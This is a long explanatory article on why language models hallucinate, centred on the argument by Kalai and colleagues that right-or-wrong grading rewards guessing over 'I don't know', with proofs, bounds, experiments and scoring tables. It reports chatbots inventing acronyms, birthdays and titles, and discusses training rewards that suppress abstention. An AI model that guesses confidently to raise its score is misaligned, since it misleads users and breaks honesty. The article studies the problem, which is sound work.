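# Hallucination as guessing rewarded by grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

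## The claim that grading teaches language models to guess

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and they sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. (Some prefer confabulation, the neurologists' term for an answer that a person makes up without realizing it.) In September 2025 three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech proposed that hallucination persists in otherwise capable systems because the usual way of scoring models gives no credit for "I don't know" (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, with experiments, in April 2026.

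Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) open the revised version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with a small test. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 replied that the letters can mean different things but that a common meaning is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials are not PGGB, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. A diagram in the paper includes two replies that would have been better, "Production Guild of Great Britain", which is apparently the meaning they had in mind, and "I don't know".

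The 2025 paper has an example that is harder to excuse. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give the date only "if you know". In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different incorrect title, and none gave the correct year.

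Some newer models do better on the birthday question. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to name a date when given the same prompt, while DeepSeek's default chat model still gave three wrong dates in a row. When the prompt offered the option of admitting ignorance, the DeepSeek model replied that it did not know. This was one person's quick check, but it suggests that a model able to admit ignorance may still not do so by default.

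### How the falsehoods arise and why they stay

The claim has two parts, which belong to different stages in the making of a model.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the model assigns high probability to the words that come next in a huge body of text. Nobody marks the sentences in that text as true or false. The resulting base model learns patterns, such as spelling and grammar, and facts that the text repeats often, but it has trouble with one-off facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Kalai and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that a model that fits its training text well will make errors of this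 kind even if every sentence in the text is true.

The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Post-training reduces hallucination, so the errors of base models cannot fully explain why an assistant invents stock-market funds.

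The other half of the claim is about the benchmarks developers use to test their models. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, has 2,294 programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic fields. Public tables called leaderboards rank models by their scores. Most of the influential benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstention (declining to answer).

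Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that differ only in what they do when unsure. Model A signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses. (A "guess" here is a specific answer with a modest chance of being right, and the word implies nothing about intent.) Model B scores higher under binary grading because some of its guesses are correct and the wrong ones lose no points. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams. On their account, language models are always in "test-taking" mode, whereas students also learn outside school that a confident mistake can have consequences.

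The argument therefore depends on the habit of guessing carrying over from tests to ordinary use. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that developers could train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. Kalai and colleagues do not show that this is impossible, but they point out that an ordinary benchmark question does not state how a wrong answer will be scored, so the question itself contains little that would help a model distinguish an exam from a request for help.

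### Confidence and calibration

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in it tracks how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the usual term for how well confidence matches correctness. The usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues adapt from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she announces a 30% chance of rain, and her other percentages are similarly accurate. Likewise, when a well-calibrated language model assigns answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct.

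A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible birthdays of a stranger. It is well calibrated, because each date is right about 1 time in 365. But if the model names a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid such errors, it also needs a rule for when to answer. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model hallucinates every time but has no calibration error because it gives each answer a confidence of 0%.

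There is some evidence that post-training disturbs calibration. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model is well calibrated, but the model is less so after reinforcement learning. The charts cover only one model, and they don't show whether binary grading or some other part of its training caused the difference.

### Two routes from a score to a model's behaviour

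A test score affects a model only when somebody uses it. Developers can use it in two ways, and much of the confusion about the paper comes from conflating them.

One way grading can teach a model to guess is by serving as the reward in training. For example, the training algorithm might sample eight answers to a birthday question from the model, seven different dates and one "I don't know". If all the dates are wrong, all eight answers score 0 and the algorithm favors none of them. If one date happens to be right, it scores 1, and the algorithm makes it more probable and the other seven answers, including "I don't know", less probable. Over many thousands of questions, this training never makes abstention more probable and sometimes makes it less probable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes this scoring as the standard binary reward for short factual questions, and in the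 training runs of *KARL* (2026) binary rewards "entirely suppress abstention".

Even without an answer key, human raters or a reward model (a second model that imitates their judgments) may prefer a confident invention because they can't tell that it is false. The LessWrong post says its author thought of this explanation before reading the paper's. In this explanation, training also rewards the invention, but the problem is the grader's lack of knowledge. Giving some credit for abstention might not fix this, because the grader would still mark the invention as correct.

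The other way is to use the score to choose between models. A laboratory tests several candidate models, or several methods of making one, and builds the next model on whichever scores best. The test doesn't change any model's weights, but after enough rounds the models that remain are those that do well under the scoring rule. If the rule favours guessing, they will tend to guess. Kalai and colleagues describe this route in the *Nature* version, where they write that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development" and name the selection of data, architectures and algorithms as places where this happens.

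On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. A team that looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers. OpenAI still released the more cautious model, so accuracy on this test can't have been its only criterion.

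If binary rewards in training cause the guessing, a laboratory can change its reward on its own. If selection by public benchmarks causes it, the benchmarks themselves have to change, because a laboratory that acts alone ranks lower. The training route is also easier to test, since researchers can train the same model under different rewards and compare the results. The selection route is a claim about how developers make decisions, which is much harder to test by experiment.

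The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* relies on selection. Its discussion of post-training is based on a survey of ten benchmarks and a short proof about the best way to answer under binary grading. The paper contains no training experiment, and it proposes changing how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored. The experiments in the *Nature* version test finished models without retraining them. In a talk about the work, co-author Vempala called it "entirely theoretical".

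Many readers have nevertheless taken it as proof that training teaches models to guess. The Slashdot user sciencehabit shared a report from *Science* under the headline *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. According to United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts*, AI systems "learn that confident guessing beats honest uncertainty". Critics read it the same way. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) attributes to OpenAI the view that models learn overconfident speculation "during training", then argues against that view. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats benchmarks, leaderboards and reward models as a single source of bad incentives.

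OpenAI and Vempala have partly encouraged this claim. OpenAI states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and that scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess, which means grading acts through developers' choices about models. A few paragraphs later on the same page, OpenAI warns that "models will keep learning to guess". In a short talk, Vempala observes that current evaluations are binary and concludes that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as badly as errors. That may well be true of many training runs, but it does not follow from a survey of leaderboards.

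The LessWrong post also raises a problem with the selection argument. If developers build models to maximise benchmark scores, it is unclear why the leading closed models hallucinate much less than before while their scores keep climbing. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. Their argument still holds if selection by accuracy is only one of several pressures, and slows but does not prevent the adoption of methods that reduce errors. This claim is more plausible than the stronger one the headlines suggest.

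### Three readings of the same behaviour

Suppose a model has just given a false birthday. There are at least three ways to describe what went wrong.

Hallucination may be a competence failure, in which the model lacks the knowledge to answer or the ability to detect that it lacks this knowledge. Ackermann and Emanuilov defend an extreme form of this view. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has no internal means of detecting when its output is no longer grounded in fact. If hallucination is a competence failure, false answers should become more frequent as questions get harder, and changing the reward alone should not teach a model to abstain when appropriate.

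Hallucination may be a reward-directed bias, a tendency to answer that comes from what earned reward rather than from the model's evidence. In that case, the model has some internal sign that its answer is doubtful but gives it anyway. Changing the reward should then change how often the model abstains, even if its knowledge stays the same, and measurements inside the model should find signs of ignorance that its answers don't show.

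Or it may be a specification flaw, in which the scoring doesn't reward what the designers want. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but binary grading gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score. If so, accuracy will sometimes rank the less useful of two models first, and a corrected score would reverse the order.

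These descriptions can all be true at once, because a specification flaw lies in the grading, whereas competence failure and reward-directed bias lie in the model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a formal example in which hallucination requires a flaw in both the reward and the agent. In that example, the reward is imperfect but still favours truth, and an agent with an accurate picture of its situation would reliably learn to be truthful. An agent with a flawed picture can settle into either truth or hallucination, depending on where it starts and on chance variations in the training data.

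Distinguishing between the readings in real models requires experiments that vary one factor at a time. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as contributors but do not separate them empirically. Naboulsi compares models before and after post-training and varies their prompts, but does not conclude that the reward is the cause, because that would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

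## Why a model trained only to predict text states falsehoods

A model can state falsehoods before anyone has graded its answers. Kalai and Vempala, who later co-wrote the grading paper, showed why in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a program that predicts text, for example to suggest the next word on a phone, should give them a fair amount of probability. If someone uses the same program to generate text, it will use the same probabilities, so it will describe lunches that nobody ate even if it predicts text well.

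### How much the training text leaves out

To turn this into a rate, Kalai and Vempala needed to estimate how much the training text leaves out. They used a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%. To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 records at random and treat it as the next bird. Its species is missing from the other 999 records exactly when it appears only once in all 1,000, which happens 5% of the time.

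Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears exactly once in the training text a monofact. If monofacts make up 5% of the statements in the text, then about 5% of further statements from the same source will be facts that the text did not contain. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about the same total probability as they have in real writing, so about 5% of its output will be statements that were not in the training text. Nearly all of these will be false, because nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and far more false statements are possible than true ones.

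The formal version holds with a probability of at least 99% for a model trained on n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration here is a number between 0 and 1, calculated by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and comparing those probabilities with the group's average probability in real text. The last two terms are very small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training text is large.

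The proof relies on strong assumptions: each document contains at most one fact, everything in the training text is true, and the model generates text without a prompt. The most important assumption is that every statement absent from the training text is equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions that relax this. Equal likelihood suits arbitrary facts, such as who ate what, but not systematic ones, such as 17 < 252395, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts.

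They also show that nobody can improve the bound much in general. Their example is a crude program that memorizes the training facts and spreads a share of probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over everything else. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

### Turning a text generator into a classifier

The 2023 proof covers only arbitrary facts and doesn't account for prompts or "I don't know" responses. The 2025 paper replaces it with a more general argument that compares generating text with the apparently easier task of recognizing whether a text is valid.

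Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. Pretraining produces a model with its own distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

Now imagine a quiz in which each question is a text and the answer is "valid" or "error". Half of the texts come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Kalai and colleagues call this the is-it-valid problem. Any language model can take the quiz without further training: look up the probability that the model gives to the text, and answer "valid" if it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. The share of wrong answers is err_iiv. For every model,

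err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for a question such as someone's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the absolute difference between the total probability of T under the model and under the training distribution.

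The proof takes a few lines:

1. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an error, which means that the error lies in T, or it can reject a valid text, which means that the valid text lies outside T.
2. Consider an error in T. The quiz picks it with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. So errors in T add at least twice as much to err as they add to err_iiv.
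3. Now consider the texts outside T. The quiz picks each valid one with half its probability under p, so twice the rate of wrongly rejected texts equals the total probability that p gives to everything outside T.
4. The model's own total outside T differs from that figure by δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors.
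5. Adding the contributions from inside and outside T gives the bound.

The bound can be very tight, as in the case of a single birthday. Suppose that the training text never mentions a certain person and that the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If we ignore "I don't know" for now, the threshold is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

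### Why prediction keeps δ small, and how abstention gets around the bound

The bound would matter little if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the texts x in the training distribution. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all its probabilities so that they still sum to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is the model's probability for T minus the training distribution's probability for T, and its absolute value is δ. If the slope isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. So a model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and that has reached even a local minimum of the loss, should have a small δ. GPT-4's good calibration before reinforcement learning is consistent with this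 argument.

A small δ is a weak requirement, because even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. An auditor can check δ fairly easily by comparing how often texts sampled from the training data and from the model's output land above the threshold.

If "I don't know" is again counted as a valid reply, a model that gives it to every question never states a falsehood, so err is 0. If the training text always names a date, this model gives all its probability to a reply that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. More generally, setting err to 0 in the inequality gives δ ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E|. When the facts are unlearnable, the right-hand side is large, so a model that never states falsehoods must depart from the statistics of its training text.

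Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text, which the theory allows for, helps less than one would expect. Suppose half of the passages about a person's birthday say that the date is unknown. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated program that, if the date never appeared in its training text, would say "I don't know" half of the time and invent a date the other half. The program matches how often people admit ignorance, but to avoid inventing dates it would need to admit ignorance whenever it lacks the date itself.

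Miscalibration alone does not prevent falsehoods, though. A model that gives "3 July" as every stranger's birthday is badly miscalibrated and almost always wrong. Working within the 2023 framework, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove more generally that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will almost surely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Falsehoods far outnumber truths, so a model that spreads that probability thinly puts nearly all of it on falsehoods, while one that concentrates it on a few statements has no basis for choosing true ones. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never saying anything new. Holding back gets it around the bound and makes it miscalibrated as a side effect.

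### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with something one could count. Each prompt c is now a question, such as a request for someone's birthday, and E_c is the set of wrong answers to it. The correct answer is random and independent of the answers to all other questions. A question is a singleton if exactly one of the N training examples answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

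err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The proof treats the birthdays missing from the training text as if they were picked at random after training. It can do this because the text contains nothing about those dates, so the trained model would be the same whatever they were. Suppose that, for one unseen person, the classifier has already accepted m of the 365 dates and rejected the rest. The chance that it rejects the true date is (365 − m)/365, and the expected share of wrong dates that it accepts is m/365. These add up to 1, and each counts for half of the quiz, so the expected error rate for that person is 1/2 whatever m is. Doubling this gives the total probability of the unseen facts, which the singleton rate estimates.

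Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of 0. The term for wrong answers is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The result then depends heavily on the number of training examples:

| Training examples (N) | Subtraction for sampling error | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | below zero |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the theorem holds but gives no useful bound. With 100 million, its bound is close to the best possible, because the calibrated program in the supplement has an error rate of at most 20.1% under the same conditions.

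Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This wording is less precise than the theorem, even apart from the small correction terms. The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 1,000 birthday statements include one about each of 200 people and 80 about each of ten celebrities, the singleton rate is 20%, although 200 of the 210 people are mentioned only once. The error rate also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Somebody who asks only about obscure people will get far more false answers. Kalai and colleagues say that this assumption is unrealistic and that error rates may be even higher when it fails.

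### Errors that rarity does not explain

Language models sometimes state falsehoods even when the question contains all the information they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 7. Models make this mistake because they process text in chunks called tokens, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word one letter at a time and counts reliably.

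The is-it-valid bound also covers such cases, because a poor model is also a poor classifier. The paper's example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. In this example, the only valid ending for "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and the only valid ending for "He lost it and was completely out of" is "his mind". Both beginnings end in "out of", so the model must make the same predictions for each. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen.

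The singleton account does not predict invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that authors want people to notice their work, so a publication tends to turn up on personal pages, in curricula vitae, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Few references are therefore likely to appear only once. Kalai and Vempala made the same point in 2023 and suggested that a model may not have the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. The *Nature* paper also attributes invented references to poor representation, and notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training text.

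That is a plausible guess, but neither paper counts how often references recur in a real training corpus. If it is right, the model fails to reproduce something it has seen repeatedly. This is still a competence failure, but a developer could fix it with more capacity or a database lookup, neither of which would supply a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also attributes errors to problems that are too hard to compute, prompts unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods in the training text.

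### Testing the theory on small models

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the theory is hard to check on the models people use. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested it on models small enough to control completely in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026.

Their simplest experiment used facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 training statements for each model and varied how often facts repeated to change the monofact rate. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it and so can easily attach a real film to the wrong director or year. Each model generated 10,000 statements. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose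 roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

The hallucination rate was well below the monofact rate. The bound allows for this gap because it subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide rather than testing it strictly, and they report that the exact coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data. Their results support the predicted direction of the effect more strongly than its size. Some of the increase in hallucination could also come from the models' limited capacity, because with the number of training statements fixed, a higher monofact rate means more distinct facts to learn.

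They also fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, hometown and employer. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when the training data had fewer monofacts.

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, disturbing calibration in the right way should reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns took a training set with a monofact rate of about 28% and, late in the training of T5-small, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The model became overconfident about those examples, which increased its miscalibration, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased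 hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. GPT-2 has the same basic design as most current chatbots, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what a developer could expect.

The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala. Both have a stake in the theory, so they may have been less critical of it than other reviewers would have been. Das and Srivastava have since repeated the basic bigram setup for their own purposes and found, as their theorem would suggest, that the hallucination rate matched the rate of statements outside the training data.

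Removing one-off facts (monofacts) from training data may also have a drawback. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because some untested scientific claims are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against results that became available only after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data had more monofacts made more correct discoveries. Keeping a model from ever going beyond its training text would prevent it from proposing new materials as well as from inventing facts.

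### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Readers have often taken theorems of this kind to mean that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala warned against this reading in 2023, but in *OpenAI Paper*, heise online still reported on the later work under the headline "Hallucinations apparently unavoidable" and wrote that OpenAI thinks they are.

Others, such as Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. They treat a model as a computable function that gives one output for each input, and the truth as another such function, f. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f for at least one input. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the kind Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models, at every stage of training,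 as the rows of a table, and all possible inputs as its columns. They then choose f so that its value for input 1 differs from the output of model 1, its value for input 2 differs from the output of model 2, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input. A variant makes every model wrong about infinitely many inputs.

The proof is sound, but it implies nothing about how often a model errs on questions that people ask, because the function f was constructed to contradict the models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) takes this view. More importantly here, f allows exactly one correct output for each input, so a model that says "I don't know" is hallucinating unless that happens to be the correct output. Under this definition, "inevitable hallucination" means that no system can answer every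 question correctly, which few people would have doubted.

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary also says that language models can abstain when they are uncertain, and Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. The claim about base models is itself slightly too strong, since a base model that only recites error-free training text makes no errors. The theorems apply to base models that fit the wider distribution of text well, which is what developers try to build.

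The reply is convincing, but although the calculator-and-database system avoids hallucination, it can answer almost nothing. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system that always abstains never hallucinates, and so restates the problem as how to avoid falsehoods while guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions.

None of the bounds on pretraining contains a reward, a benchmark or a grader, so grading cannot be the origin of these falsehoods. It can at most explain why they survive post-training. If every leaderboard gave credit for abstention, base models would still invent birthdays, because the dates are missing from their training text and they have learned to write as if the dates were there. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal, "super-intelligent" model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text. But a base model that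 spreads its probability over 365 dates is not confident in any of them, and post-training could use that low confidence as a sign that the date is missing.

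## Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy

How low a model's confidence must be before abstaining pays depends on what a wrong answer costs.

### The answering rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is more than 0 when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer when

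p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

The number t is the confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The penalty for a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t). In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3, the figure in *Nature*. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at about 67%.

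Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, then an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, with scores of 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). The best choice stays the same. Kalai and colleagues use partial credit in their experiments because people find it easier to understand.

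Binary grading has no penalty, so L and t are both 0, and answering pays however small the chance of being right. Take a test of 100 questions on which a model knows 60 answers for certain and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40. Its average score depends on the penalty and on what it does with those 40:

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
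|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 60 |
| 1/9 | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −44 | 60 |

A model that guesses on 40 questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, can expect 4 correct answers and 36 false ones. Under binary grading, it gains 4 points over saying "I don't know" and loses none for the false answers. If each false answer lost 1/9 of a point, the two policies would tie. At that penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 10%.

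A penalty also rewards a model for telling good guesses from bad ones. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on 20 of the doubtful questions and a 10% chance on the other 20. With a penalty of 1, it scores 48 if it answers everything, 60 if it never guesses and 64 if it guesses only on the first 20. Under binary grading, it scores 74 if it answers everything and 72 if it guesses only on the first 20, so a model that can tell the two groups apart gains nothing by leaving the second group unanswered.

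A small penalty for wrong answers would have reversed the SimpleQA ranking of o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. O4-mini, the older model, gave 2 more correct answers per 100 questions but 49 more wrong ones, so the two would tie at a penalty of 2/49, or about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the 0 that a program would score by always answering "I don't know".

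No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a false statement about an elevator's weight limit. A penalty that is too low for a given use favors overconfident models, and one that is too high favors overcautious ones.

### Observation 1 and its proof

In Observation 1 of their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues state that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test taker believes about the answer. They describe the test taker's uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible graders. Each grader works like an answer key that scores every plausible response 0 or 1, with a 1 for at least one of them and a 0 for every abstention. The test taker knows these rules but doesn't know which responses the grader marks as correct.

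The proof is short:

1. Every possible grader gives 1 to some response, so the probability that at least one response is correct is 1.
2. This probability cannot be greater than the sum of the separate probabilities that each response is correct, so that sum is at least 1.
3. The number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them must have a probability above 0 of being correct.
4. That response is not an abstention, because abstentions always score 0. Its average score is above 0, so it beats every abstention.

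Kalai and colleagues call the proof "trivial", but it applies broadly because it doesn't depend on how the test taker works. For example, a model with a search engine still does best by guessing when the search finds nothing. The definition of a grader leaves out questions with no correct answer. On those, a guess and an abstention both score 0, so guessing neither gains nor loses points.

The gain from guessing, which Observation 1 doesn't quantify, can be small. If the 40 doubtful questions in the earlier example were about strangers' birthdays, guessing would add about 0.11 points on average, and in nine tests out of ten it would add nothing. The incentive to guess is much stronger when the model has partial knowledge.

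Observation 1 also doesn't explain why hallucinations sound confident. It explains only why a model answers instead of abstaining, and a hedged answer is still an answer. A grader that checks only the date will give "possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" the same point as "3 July", so a model could get the highest possible score on such a test and still warn its users. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call their division into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple" and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Some earlier work on hallucination offers an explanation for the confident tone.

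### Earlier versions of the idea

The answering rule predates language models. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked on machines that read printed characters, which bad printing or electrical noise can make ambiguous. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in decision theory, assigning a penalty to each possible outcome and designing the machine to minimize the average penalty. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting a character and showed how a system's error rate depends on how often it rejects.

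In a common modern form of Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct reading and c for a rejection. The machine should name a character only if its most probable reading has a probability above 1 − c. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, the threshold is 80%. The threshold 1 − c is the same as the earlier one when c = 1/(1 + L). Binary grading corresponds to a rejection penalty of 1, which makes rejecting as bad as being wrong. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) excludes that case by requiring a larger penalty for an error than for a rejection.

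Researchers disagree about how much a system must know to use the rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a system needs to know only which side of the threshold it is on. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. If that is right, language models could abstain well without knowing their exact confidence. In an extreme case from OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

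Chow's rule covers the decision to answer but not how a language model comes to sound confident. Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, traces this to imitation. Behavior cloning trains a model to reproduce what human experts did. An expert who has more information than the model will rarely need to ask for any, so the model learns to ask just as rarely and has to guess at the information it lacks.

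Gao explains this with a formula, P(x) = Σ P(x|h)P(h), where x is what the expert writes and h is something the expert knows and the model does not. Sampling x from the left-hand side is the same as picking a value of h at random, weighted by how probable the model finds it, and then writing as if that value were known to be true. If the experts are biographers who have looked up every birthday, a model that imitates them will pick a date and state it as flatly as they do. Gao adds that nothing in the output shows that the model made the date up.

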